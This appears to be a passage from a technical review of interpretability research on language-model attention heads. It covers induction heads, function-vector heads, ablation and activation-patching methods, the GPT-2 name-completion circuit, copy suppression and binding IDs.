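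HAPAX did not eliminate induction either. Its final accuracy was 66% below the normal model's, but at roughly 30% it was still more than double the 13.3% at step 5,000, so some copying returned as training continued. The researchers think the remaining induction heads partly reflect chance. When they put the output of an early layer containing a previous-token head into an untrained model, the highest prefix-matching score in later layers rose from 0.076 to 0.122. Two of the three strongest prefix-matching heads in the finished HAPAX model already showed this tendency before training.

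A stricter version, which masked 52.5% of all tokens, also covered pairs that were merely similar to earlier ones. Random-repetition accuracy fell by 89%, and the average on abstractive tasks dropped to 10.9%. The drop on abstractive tasks could mean that abstractive learning needs some induction, but the stricter rule also removed a lot of training signal unrelated to copying, and no random control matches it. Results on individual tasks were mixed. The strict model scored 29.1% on capitals, almost the same as normal training, and did better than either of the other models at translation.

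The looser form of the 2022 hypothesis is the hardest to test this way, because HAPAX masks only exact pairs and so still rewards a head that completes A\* B\* … A with a B that is new to the text. A defender of the hypothesis could say that such heads formed under HAPAX and did the abstractive tasks. But Olsson and colleagues argued that the *same* heads copy random sequences and follow abstract patterns. That claim is difficult to maintain for these models, with only one strong prefix-matching head left.

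### What the token-loss difference measures

The two studies measured in-context learning differently, and HAPAX shows that the two measures can give very different results. In normal training, the token-loss difference jumped as it had in 2022. Under HAPAX it never jumped and eventually became negative, so the model predicted the 500th token worse than the 50th. By that measure the HAPAX model doesn't learn from its context at all, yet it was about as accurate as the normal model on abstractive tasks.

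Copying alone can produce a jump as large as the one Olsson and colleagues saw. In an invented example, the next token completes a repeated pair in 5% of texts at position 50 and in 30% at position 500, because a longer text offers more to repeat. If a model learns only to copy, and this reduces its loss by 1 nat wherever a pair repeats, its average loss falls by 0.05 nats at position 50 and by 0.30 nats at position 500. The token-loss difference then rises by 0.25 nats, the same as the observed jump from 0.15 to 0.4.

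The HAPAX paper tested this explanation by recalculating the measure on texts where copying could predict neither the 50th token nor the 500th. The sudden jump in the normal model disappeared, and the two models no longer differed significantly.

The timing in normal training points the same way. In the two additional runs, the token-loss difference of the normally trained models peaked at about step 1,600. Their accuracy on abstractive tasks, with the answer excluded, stayed below 3% until about step 3,000. At roughly 2.1 million tokens per step, that is a delay of nearly 3 billion tokens. If the phase change had brought this ability with it, accuracy should have risen much sooner. (A model may of course learn something useful well before its answers are good enough to count as correct.)

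Olsson and colleagues had themselves noticed that, after the phase change, the measure was nearly the same for a two-layer model as for one with 13 billion parameters. Large models predict better, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens of a text, so subtracting one loss from another cancels it out. The measure even rose when they damaged a model by removing most of the heads that weren't induction heads. It is hard to see how such a measure could track a model's ability to pick up a new task.

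This evidence strengthens part of the 2022 claim. The phase change is real, and induction heads do seem to cause the jump in the token-loss difference, since discouraging copying removed the jump in a model with a billion parameters. The original evidence for a model that size was only correlational. If in-context learning means a lower loss later in a text, as Olsson and colleagues defined it, then induction heads probably cause most of the sudden gain. The results for abstractive tasks don't fit the broader reading, that models acquire in-context learning in general during the phase change.

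Those results show that a model can learn such tasks without a burst of strong induction heads, but not that normally trained models learn them independently of the induction circuit. Removing the two strongest previous-token heads brought the normal model's accuracy close to zero, while the HAPAX model's accuracy declined more gradually as the researchers removed such heads. Few-shot learning in normally trained models may therefore depend partly on heads that the induction circuit also uses, even though a model trained differently can manage with less of that circuit.

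## Which heads few-shot learning needs, tested by removing them

Few-shot learning collapses in the normally trained HAPAX model when previous-token heads are removed, but this result doesn't show which later heads few-shot learning needs. Olsson and colleagues had proposed induction heads. Later experiments on larger models point mainly to a different type, the *function-vector head*, whose output carries a summary of the task that the prompt's examples demonstrate.

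### Ways of removing a head

*Zero ablation* replaces a head's output with zeros, and *mean ablation* replaces it with the head's average output over a set of texts. Yin and Steinhardt mainly used mean ablation but also tried substituting the output of a different head picked at random.

Zero ablation can exaggerate how much a head matters. Suppose one number in a head's output is 9 on half of all prompts and 11 on the other half, and later layers have adapted to a value of about 10. Mean ablation sets the number to 10, which erases the difference between the two halves but moves the number by only 1. Zero ablation moves it by 9 or 11, which may disrupt the later layers even if they never used the difference.

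The result of mean ablation depends on which texts go into the average. If a head's output represents the current task, averaging over prompts for that task alone would preserve the information the experiment is meant to remove. Yin and Steinhardt average over prompts for many tasks, so the averaged output does not identify any one of them.

Both methods can also make a head look less important than it is, because other heads may compensate. In GPT-2's circuit for completing names, backup heads take over when researchers remove the main ones. Normalization can also hide a head's importance, even when no other head changes. Suppose two heads each add 3 to the evidence for the right answer, and the rest of the final vector has length 4 and is at right angles to that evidence. The last step then rescales the whole vector to length 1. With both heads, the evidence after rescaling is $6/\sqrt{6^2+4^2}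 = 0.83$. With one head it is $3/5 = 0.60$, and with neither it is 0. Each head supplies half of the original evidence, but removing one reduces the rescaled evidence by only 28%.

Olsson and colleagues point out that MLP layers further complicate these tests. An MLP layer may use the output of two heads but work reasonably well with either one, so removing one head at a time hides the importance of both. A head with no meaningful role may also happen to shift the input to some neurons, so that removing it breaks them.

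One head can belong to two types. If researchers remove the 100 heads with the strongest induction behavior and few-shot accuracy falls, the cause may be the loss of a few of them that also do something else.

### Ablations in small models, examples from a large one

Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations, removing one head at a time from copies of their small models saved throughout training. This is a sound way to measure what each head adds in an attention-only model with frozen attention patterns, because the logits are nearly a sum of separate contributions from the heads. Induction heads accounted for almost all of the token-loss difference in these models from the start of the phase change to the end of training.

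The researchers also explain why removing most of the other heads raised the token-loss difference. A model can predict some tokens from either general knowledge or the context. If removing a head impairs the model's use of general knowledge, the context helps with more tokens, and the gap in loss between early and late tokens grows.

They had no ablations for their full-scale models, and noted that the compute required grows faster than model size. The number of heads grows roughly with the cube root of the number of parameters, and the compute needed to test each head grows in proportion to the number of parameters. Testing every head in a model 1,000 times larger therefore takes about 10,000 times as much compute.

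For large models, they relied partly on examples of what individual heads do. They measured the translation head and the pattern-matching head from their model with 13 billion parameters on repeated random tokens, along with a head that copies literally:

| Head | Prefix-matching score | Copying score |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Translation | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Pattern matching | 0.94 | 0.69 |

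The translation head's attention moves steadily through the earlier version of a sentence, jumping ahead or back where the word order differs. The pattern-matching head can ignore a line that shares a word but has the wrong combination of categories. At "January bird", it attends mainly to "April fish", which is also a month followed by an animal, and not to "gray bird".

Olsson and colleagues suggest two ways one head could both copy exact tokens and match meanings. It may follow a general rule of finding something similar and copying what came next, with exact copying as a special case. Or it may copy tokens when it reads the embeddings directly, and match meanings when it reads what earlier layers have added, for example if those layers represent an English word and its French translation the same way.

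The researchers counted all three as induction heads, but the translation head fits the attention part of their definition much better than the copying part. The examples also don't show that the model would translate worse without this head, which only an ablation could test.

### How to extract a function vector

Todd and colleagues searched for whichever heads carry information about the task, rather than asking what a known type of head contributes. Their method is easiest to follow on the task of giving a country's capital. Their main model, GPT-J, has 6 billion parameters and 448 heads.

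1. *Average.* They run the model on many prompts such as "Italy: Rome, Japan: Tokyo, …, Netherlands:" and average each head's output at the last position. The countries differ from prompt to prompt, so anything specific to one country should mostly average out.
2. *Shuffle.* They run the model on prompts with the answers mixed up, such as "Italy: Tokyo, Japan: Rome, …, Netherlands:", which no longer demonstrate the task.
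3. *Replace and score.* On the shuffled prompt, they replace one head's output with its average from step 1 and measure the change in the probability of the right answer.
4. *Add up.* They average each head's score over many prompts and tasks and pick the ten heads with the highest scores. The sum of those heads' average outputs for the capitals task is its *function vector*.

If $\tilde p$ is a shuffled prompt, $y$ its right answer and $\bar a^t$ the head's average output for task $t$, the head's score on that prompt is

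$$P(y \mid \tilde p,\ a := \bar a^t) - P(y \mid \tilde p)$$

With invented numbers, if the replacement raises the probability of "Amsterdam" from 0.10 to 0.16, the head scores 0.06.

To test the function vector, the researchers added it to the residual stream at the last position of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers. With the vector added, GPT-J gave the right capital 83.2% of the time when the prompt was just a country's name, with no examples. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After "When you think of Netherlands," GPT-J normally continued with tulips, windmills and cheese, but with the vector it continued "you think of Amsterdam".

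The table gives averages over six tasks, which included antonyms, plurals and translation into French as well as capitals.

| Model | Shuffled examples | With function vector | No examples | With function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

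These figures cover only questions the model answers correctly when given ten proper examples, so they measure how much of its existing ability the vector restores. The choice of heads also matters. Adding the average of the whole residual stream at one layer instead brought GPT-J to only 9.5% without examples.

The vector for capitals is an average over many countries, so it can't contain "Amsterdam" in particular. When Todd and colleagues passed it straight through the unembedding, the most probable tokens were "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid". So a function vector carries some information about the kind of answer, but it also carries other information. For the task of capitalizing a word, the researchers built a new vector to match the function vector's 100 most probable tokens, and it reached 5.7%, compared with 70.5% for the original. Function vectors also lose most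 of their effect when added in late layers, which suggests that the layers after the insertion find the capital.

Some function vectors can be added and subtracted to make a vector for a new task. The researchers had vectors for three tasks on a list of countries: naming the first country, naming the last country, and giving the first country's capital. They added the vectors for the second and third tasks and subtracted the vector for the first. The result made GPT-J give the last country's capital 60% of the time, compared with 32% when it got ten worked examples. But the same method for translating the last word in a list into French worked only 6% of the time, compared with 45% with examples.

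The ten heads attend mostly to the answers in the examples. An induction head would do much the same, because the prompt ends with the colon before the missing answer, and an answer followed each earlier colon. But an induction head raises the probability of "Rome" and "Tokyo", both wrong here, whereas a function-vector head's output makes later layers produce the right capital. The two types can therefore have similar QK circuits but different OV circuits. This would explain why they are easy to confuse, although not all ten heads attended like induction heads when Todd and colleagues gave the model repeated tokens.

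### Removing one type and sparing the other

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. Each head's induction score was its prefix-matching score on a repeated sequence of 50 random tokens, and its function-vector score came from Todd and colleagues' method. In each model, they classed the top 2% of heads by induction score as induction heads and the top 2% by function-vector score as function-vector heads. They used 26 tasks to choose the function-vector heads and 19 others to test the ablations.

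The two groups had no heads in common in seven of the 12 models, and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the others. This result means little for the smallest model, where each group is a single head (2% of 48). In the models with 1,024 heads, each group has about 20 heads, and two random groups of that size would share 0.4 heads on average. Function-vector heads tended to be in slightly later layers.

The two scores were nevertheless correlated. In most models, function-vector heads ranked at around the 90th to 95th percentile by induction score, and induction heads ranked about as high by function-vector score. In a model with 1,024 heads, that is roughly 50th to 100th place. So removing the top tenth of heads by induction score also removes many of the function-vector heads.

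In the first round of ablations, removing function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy the most, but removing induction heads also reduced it more than removing random heads did. As the researchers removed more heads, up to 20% of the total, the two curves converged.

They then repeated the experiment with what they call exclusion, sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads when removing induction heads, and the top 2% of induction heads when removing function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now lowered few-shot accuracy only about as much as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still lowered it substantially. The two types of head mattered about equally in the smallest model, and the gap between them widened as models got larger. The findings also held under zero ablation and random replacement, so they don't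 depend on the choice of mean ablation.

The token-loss difference gave almost the opposite result. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads worsened it more than removing function-vector heads did, though this gap narrowed in larger models.

These experiments are good evidence that large models can do these tasks without their strongest induction heads. They are weaker evidence that function vectors explain how the models do the tasks, because the researchers selected the two groups of heads differently. They chose induction heads by where those heads attend on random tokens, but function-vector heads by their effect on few-shot answers. Heads that matter for 26 few-shot tasks are likely to matter for 19 similar ones, whatever mechanism they use. Exclusion also doesn't explain the heads that score high on both measures, which might help through either mechanism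 or both.

Function vectors were more effective in some models than in others. Adding one to a shuffled prompt restored most of the lost accuracy in most models, but not in the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. Llama 2's function-vector scores were low compared with those of other models, and the researchers don't know why.

### Heads that change type during training

Yin and Steinhardt also tracked individual heads across eight training checkpoints of each of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps. Function-vector scores began to rise later, at around step 16,000, and kept rising until training ended. Many of the heads that finished as function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. The researchers found no head that changed in the other direction.

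One hypothesis is that heads first learn induction, which is simpler, and then become function-vector heads, which are more useful and need similar attention patterns. Few-shot accuracy fits this to some extent, since it began to improve at about the time induction heads appeared and kept improving as function-vector heads developed. But some function-vector heads had low induction scores throughout training, so not every head needs to learn induction first.

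Yin and Steinhardt also consider that these heads may keep doing induction while taking on other work, which would spread out their attention and lower their induction scores. But they point out that removing function-vector heads with *low* induction scores still hurts few-shot accuracy badly, which would be odd if the heads were useful because they combined the two kinds of work.

The HAPAX model managed abstractive tasks with only one strong induction head, so a model doesn't seem to need many induction heads as precursors to function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt propose testing this more directly by removing induction heads during training and checking whether function-vector heads still develop.

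### Copying a token and copying a meaning

Some heads copy whole words from the context rather than individual tokens. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) calls these *concept induction heads* and compares them with ordinary, or *token*, induction heads. Feucht and colleagues looked for them because a translation may have a different number of tokens from the original. "Pommes de terre" is several tokens of French, while "potatoes" may be two tokens of English, so a head that copies one token at a time seems badly suited to translation.

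Their search used words that split into several tokens, such as "waxwing", which can become "w", "ax" and "wing". The prompt is a string of random tokens followed by the word, and then the same random tokens again. At the last of the repeated tokens, the model should predict "w". They took a head's output at that position and patched it into a run in which the first half of the prompt was different. They then checked whether the patch raised the probability of "ax", one token further on. A head that copies only the next token should not raise it, but a head that carries the whole word might. To find token induction heads, they used random tokens in place of the word and measured the effect on the very next token.

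In the four models tested, each with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, the top-scoring token heads and concept heads were mostly different heads, and the two scores were uncorrelated. When Llama 2 was about to copy "windowpane", split into "window", "p" and "ane", its token heads attended to "window" and its concept heads to "ane". The end of a word is a sensible place to get its meaning from, because it is the first position where the model has access to the whole word.

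The distinction isn't perfectly sharp. One head in Llama 2 had the third-highest score for copying tokens but also attended strongly to the ends of words. Feucht and colleagues suggest that some heads may simply copy the next "thing", whether a token or a word.

For the ablations, they gave the models a list of ten words followed by the beginning of a matching list, for example of English translations, and replaced the chosen heads' outputs with averages over random documents. In Llama 2 the results were:

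| Task | Token heads removed | Concept heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Copy a list of nonsense tokens | Fails | Still works |
| Copy a list of English words | Still works | Still works |
| Put the words in capitals | Still works | Still works |
| Translate, or give synonyms or antonyms | Still works | Accuracy drops |

The model can copy English words either way, so it could lose one set of heads and use the other. This is another case where removing heads has no visible effect on a task they can do.

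Without its 32 strongest token heads, Llama 2 began to paraphrase. When asked to repeat a sentence that begins "I have reread, not without pleasure, my comments to his lines", it wrote "I have reread my comments on his lines". After the same kind of removal, Llama 3 rewrote a Python loop as a more compact expression with the same meaning.

The pattern was similar in Llama 3 and OLMo 2. In Pythia, removing token heads had less clear effects, but removing concept heads still reduced performance more on tasks that involve meaning than on the others. The separation between the two kinds of head was also weaker for single-token words, where token heads may be able to help with meaning.

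### What to express, and which operation to apply

Concept heads and function-vector heads both matter for translation, but Feucht and colleagues found that concept heads carry the word's meaning while function-vector heads carry the output language. They patched the outputs of concept heads from a prompt that translates "child" from Spanish into Italian into a prompt that translates a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model then produced the Chinese word for "child". When they instead patched function-vector heads from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one, the model answered in English but still translated the word from the German-to-Russian prompt.

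So the concept heads carry the intended meaning of the answer, and the function-vector heads carry what to do with that meaning. But the two groups overlap. In both Llama models, the head with the highest concept score also had by far the highest function-vector score.

These results qualify those of Yin and Steinhardt. Their induction score, measured on random tokens, identifies token heads, because random tokens form no words whose meaning a head could copy. Removing high-scoring heads may therefore leave most concept heads in place. The finding that few-shot learning hardly needs induction heads applies to literal copying and provides little evidence about the looser version of the 2022 hypothesis, in which a head matches and copies meanings.

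The tasks also differ. In Feucht and colleagues' lists, the word to translate comes many tokens before its translation, so some head has to fetch it, whereas in a standard few-shot prompt the query word comes just before the answer. Concept heads may matter less in standard prompts, but testing this would require ablating them there.

### Tasks that fail without induction heads

*A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models* (Saanum, Demircan and colleagues, 2025) reports a case where induction heads are close to indispensable. Its test sequences consist of fixed chunks in random order. A simplified example has the chunks A B C, B C A and C B A. A follows C in the second chunk, but B follows C in the third. A head therefore has to find earlier copies of C in the same kind of chunk, not just any earlier copy. The tests used four chunks, each an ordering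 of eight random tokens, and each chunk appeared eight times, for 256 tokens in all. A harder version also arranged the chunks into larger repeating groups.

Three models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, learned to predict both kinds of sequence from the context. When the researchers set the output of every induction head to zero, the two smaller models fell to chance. The largest stayed above chance but did much worse. Zeroing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, had a small or negligible effect, so the drop probably wasn't just the result of giving later layers unfamiliar input.

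As a sequence went on, some induction heads in later layers attended more and more to tokens from the right kind of chunk, while those in earlier layers attended to every possible successor. These selective heads also helped with ordinary text. One passage mentions the Alamo in San Antonio and the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. It ends "after seeing the Alamo, I realized how much I liked San", or words to that effect, and the model has to predict the rest of the name. A selective head attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while a head from an early layer attended about equally to both.

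To find out where this selectivity comes from, Saanum and colleagues removed one previous-token head from the layer before a selective induction head. The induction head still attended mostly to tokens that had followed the current one, but it lost nearly all of its preference for the right kind of chunk. So the previous-token head must have carried more than the previous token's identity. The researchers suggest that a chain of such heads, each looking one token back, can pass information forward from several tokens away.

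In a smaller study, *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) set the output of the strongest induction head to zero in several small models and tested them on completing a copied sequence. In OPT-125M and the Pythia models with 160 and 410 million parameters, removing that head hurt performance more than removing any of 24 random heads. The effect was weak or not significant in the GPT-2 family, although GPT-2 also has strong induction heads. When only one is removed, the others may still do the copying.

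Saldaña Ulloa also removed the MLP layer beside the head, and this hurt copying as much or more. In the Pythia model with 70 million parameters, the score fell by 2.16 without the MLP layer and by 1.41 without the head. He concludes only that induction heads contribute to copying, and does not claim that attention matters more than MLP layers. The comparison is uneven because an MLP layer in that model has about 16 times as many weights as one head, and removing so large a component could damage almost any ability, not just copying.

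### Why the results differ

Most of the disagreement comes from differences in what the tests require. In a random sequence, the next token appears earlier in the prompt and can't be predicted from anything learned in training, so the model fails without induction heads to find and copy it. When a prompt lists countries with their capitals and ends in "Netherlands:", the answer, Amsterdam, isn't in the prompt, but the model learned it in training. The model needs to infer that the task is to name capitals. Removing induction heads has little effect here because they can only suggest capitals already listed, while removing function-vector heads removes the information about the task.

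The token-loss difference behaves more like the first kind of test, because a long text repeats many names and phrases. Olsson and colleagues used that measure in their small-model ablations, while Yin and Steinhardt tested few-shot learning in larger models, so both sets of results can be right.

In Yin and Steinhardt's models with fewer than 160 million parameters, removing either type of head affected the token-loss difference no more than removing random heads, but Olsson and colleagues found a large effect in small models, including some with MLP layers. The two studies used different models and chose which heads to remove in different ways, and Yin and Steinhardt's comparison did not remove the heads that scored highly for both types. Any of these differences might explain the discrepancy.

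The task may also explain why few-shot learning in the normally trained HAPAX model survived the loss of induction heads but collapsed without previous-token heads. To attend to the answers in the examples, a function-vector head needs to identify the tokens that directly follow a colon, and a previous-token head supplies that information. If function-vector heads get it from previous-token heads, they share the first half of the induction circuit and replace the second half. That would also explain how a head can change from one type to the other during training without relearning where to attend.

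## How models bind names to attributes, tested by swapping activations

Activation patching is better suited than removing a head to studying what information the head's output carries, because removal can show only that the model needs the head. Researchers have used patching to work out how a model tracks which name has which role in a sentence, and which person goes with which attribute. In several of these studies, the heads pass on something more abstract than a copied word, such as a pointer to a place in the text.

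### Two prompts that differ in one name

A good model continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" with "John". Researchers copy one internal vector from the run on the first prompt into the run on the second and check whether the answer moves from "John" toward "Mary".

The outcomes of some patches are certain in advance. Patching any position before the changed name does nothing, because each position attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the vectors there are the same in both runs. Replacing the embedding of the changed name turns the second prompt into the first. Replacing the last layer's vector at the last position produces the first prompt's output. The informative patches are the ones in between, which show at which layers the information leaves the changed name's position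 and by what route it reaches the last position.

Researchers often measure the change by the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Suppose this difference is 3 on the first prompt and −3 on the second. If patching one head's output raises it from −3 to −1, the patch has closed a third of the gap. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) prefer this measure to probabilities because each component adds to the logits. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability from 50% to 88%, or from 0.1% to only 0.7%, depending on where it starts. But the logit difference can also mislead, because a patch that breaks the model pushes all the logits closer together. The difference then moves from −3 toward 0, which looks like a partial success. Checking the two logits separately guards against this.

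If patching a vector changes the answer, the vector carries information that distinguishes the two prompts, and later parts of the model use it. The patched component may have computed that information or only passed it on. Patching also can't show what the model does the same way for both prompts. Both call for a name, so patching the parts of the model that make it predict a name at all would change very little. The result holds only for prompts like the ones tested.

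The direction of the patch also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using one head, which copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one neuron, which responds to the two words together. Copying the neuron's activation from this prompt into a run on random words (*denoising*) restores "Prize". Copying the head's output doesn't, because the neuron also needs "Peace". Copying either activation from the random-word run into the "Nobel Peace" run (*noising*) breaks the answer. Denoising tests whether an activation is enough to restore a behavior, and noising tests whether the behavior depends on it.

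When either of two components can supply the information needed for an answer, noising only one of them leaves the answer unchanged. An unchanged answer is therefore weak evidence that the patched vector lacks that information. *PatchLens* (2026), a version of these techniques for non-experts, overstates the result when it says that an unchanged answer means the model encoded the relevant information elsewhere.

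### The circuit for completing a name

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, completes sentences like the first prompt. The model gives the right name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time. The average logit difference is 3.56, a difference that makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

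The researchers worked backward from the output. With path patching, they replaced each head's direct contribution to the logits with its contribution from a sentence containing three unrelated names. This removed the information about which name occurs twice. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. The researchers then searched for the heads that affected those heads' queries, and continued back toward the input. They found 26 heads of seven types.

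| Type of head | Number | Active at | Attends to | What it writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | "went" | First "John" | That the previous token was "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | Second "John" | First "John" | Where the first "John" is |
| Induction | 4 | Second "John" | "went" | Where the first "John" is, and that the name is repeated |
| S-inhibition | 4 | "to" | Second "John" | A signal that steers the name movers away from "John" |
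| Name mover | 3 | "to" | "Mary" | A higher logit for "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 2 | "to" | "Mary" | A lower logit for "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 8 | "to" | Varies, often "Mary" | Little, unless the name movers are missing |

The "S" in "S-inhibition heads" stands for the subject of the second clause, here John. Apart from its negative and backup heads, the circuit works by ruling out the name that occurs twice and outputting the other. Its heads also combine in all three possible ways. Previous-token heads change the induction heads' keys, duplicate-token and induction heads change the S-inhibition heads' values, and S-inhibition heads change the name movers' queries.

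On average, the name movers put 59% of their attention on the right name. When the researchers passed the vector at a name through a name mover's OV circuit and on to the logits, that name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. When they patched the S-inhibition heads' effect on the name movers' queries, the name movers' attention shifted from "Mary" to the first "John".

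The S-inhibition heads might steer the name movers away from the word "John" or away from whichever name is in John's position. To find out which, Wang and colleagues patched in the heads' outputs from altered sentences. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", for example, the repeated name is still John, but its first occurrence has moved to where Mary was. The table gives the logit difference in the original sentence after each patch.

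| Signal about the word | Same position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| From an unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing only the position signal made the model favor "John". Reversing only the word signal roughly halved its preference for "Mary". A sum in which the position signal contributes ±2.31 and the word signal ±0.99 fits all six numbers fairly well. Adding text before the sentence made no difference, so the position signal probably encodes how far apart the two occurrences of "John" are, not how far each is from the start of the text.

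The position signal comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Replacing their outputs with those from sentences with a different position signal lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Using sentences with a different repeated name in the same place had less than 8% of that effect. The two strongest induction heads pass the usual test on repeated random tokens, including copying, but in this circuit the location in their output matters far more than which word is there. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the heads produce this output, and did not check the weights as Elhage and colleagues had for the two-layer model.

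### Backup heads and copy suppression

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, although they had expected the model to fail. Other heads in the last layers had taken over. The researchers identified eight of these, but only four closely resembled name movers. Two others attended equally to both names, one mostly copied "John", and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses. The researchers suggest that the redundancy comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but they did not test this.

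The negative name movers seem harder to explain, since they lower the probability of the right answer. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied one of them, head 10.7, on ordinary web text as well as on the name task. They found that it corrects other parts of the model that copy too readily. After "All's fair in love and", for instance:

1. Earlier layers predict "love", because it has already occurred.
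2. Head 10.7 forms a query from this prediction and attends back to "love".
3. It lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

The head's weights fit this account. For 85% of the vocabulary, attending to a token makes its logit one of the ten that fall most. For 96%, a query made from the prediction of a token matches that token better than any other. When the researchers deleted everything the head does except suppressing tokens that the model was already predicting, what remained reproduced 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the model's output.

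The head is therefore useful on ordinary text, and the name task happens to be a case where the copied word is right. Without the direct effect of head 10.7, GPT-2 small goes from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. McDougall and colleagues think the "anti-induction" heads reported by Olsson and colleagues are the same kind of head, but don't claim to know why such heads form.

Copy suppression also explains part of the model's resilience to losing its name movers. When the name movers predict "Mary", the negative heads attend to "Mary" more and lower its logit. Without the name movers, the negative heads suppress "Mary" less, so its logit falls less than one would expect. The two negative heads account for 39% of the total compensation. Backup heads also compensate. They attend to a name less while the name movers are copying it, so removing the name movers makes them attend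 to it more and copy it. It is less clear what the backup heads detect, since changing the part of their input that represents the predicted name had little effect on most of them.

### Testing the whole circuit

Wang and colleagues set three tests for a circuit. In each, they removed heads by mean ablation, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. These averages still contain some information, such as the fact that a name comes next.

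*Faithfulness* measures how closely the circuit alone matches the whole model's performance. Removing every head outside the circuit reduced the logit difference from 3.56 by 0.46, leaving 87% of it.

*Completeness* asks whether the circuit includes everything the model uses. A model might have two separate circuits, each sufficient for the task, and either one would then pass the faithfulness test alone. The researchers therefore removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and compared the results. If $F$ is the average logit difference, $C$ the circuit, $M$ the model and $K$ the set of heads removed, then

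$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small for every $K$. It was small when they chose $K$ at random or removed a whole type of head. But when they searched for the worst case, they found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's entire logit difference. The circuit fails this test, and most of the sets that expose the failure mix several types of head in no obvious pattern.

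*Minimality* requires every head in the circuit to contribute. Each head contributed at least 1% of the original logit difference once the researchers had removed a suitable set of other heads.

The faithfulness score is the least informative of the three. A 13-head circuit with no backup or negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the 26-head circuit did. But removing random sets of heads, or whole types of heads, easily showed that the smaller circuit was incomplete.

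The researchers also used the circuit to make the model fail. Because the circuit depends on detecting the repeated name, they added a sentence that repeats the other name too, such as "Mary had a good day" between the pair's trip to the store and John's gift. The model then preferred "John", the wrong answer, 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence repeated "John" instead. The researchers admit that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

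The researchers left the MLP layers in place in all of these tests. When they did remove MLP layers, taking out any one except the first did little harm. But the model couldn't do the task when all the MLP layers after the first were removed, so the 26 heads are not a complete mechanism.

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed that the 87% score depends heavily on the removal method. The score rose when they cut connections between heads instead of removing heads' whole outputs. It fell when they replaced outputs with those from one other sentence instead of an average, and also when they removed heads at every position instead of only at those outside the circuit. Some combinations gave scores below 0%, meaning that the circuit gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one. Cutting connections at specific positions,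 the method that best matches Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, gave a median score well over 100%.

The circuit's score even depends on the order of averaging. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Averaging the percentages for each sentence gives 138%. The actual scores for individual sentences varied widely, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many of the sentences.

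Miller and colleagues argue that the method used to remove a component partly defines the task being studied. They examined a tiny model whose exact algorithm is known, in which one connection carries only token positions, which are the same for every text. Setting the connection to zero destroys the position information, so that method counts the connection as part of the circuit, whereas replacing its value with the one from another text changes nothing and so excludes it. Similarly, replacing activations in GPT-2 with their average over sentences with other names tests how the model selects *which* name to output, while setting them to zero also tests how it determines that the output should be a name.

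This criticism affects the overall score more than the account of the individual heads, which also draws on attention patterns, copying scores and the experiments with the position signal. Those experiments test the prediction that the model will switch to a particular wrong name, which a generally damaged model would be unlikely to do.

### Tags shared by both members of a pair

Many questions require a model to connect two items, whereas completing the sentence about Mary and John only requires it to rule out a name. Suppose a prompt says that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. To say which city Bob lives in, a model has to connect Bob with Thailand. It can learn from training that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, but the link between Bob and Thailand exists only in the prompt. Making such links is called *binding*.

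Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, propose that the model adds the same abstract tag, a *binding ID*, to both members of a pair. If they number the pairs from 0, the vectors at "Bob" and "Thailand" are

$$Z_{\text{Bob}} = f_E(\text{Bob}) + b_E(1), \qquad Z_{\text{Thailand}} = f_A(\text{Thailand}) + b_A(1)$$

The $f$ terms depend only on the word, and the $b$ terms only on which pair it belongs to. "Alice" gets the tag $b_E(0)$ and "France" gets $b_A(0)$, which the model matches even though names and countries have different forms of the tag. To answer a question about Bob, the model retrieves the country whose tag matches his.

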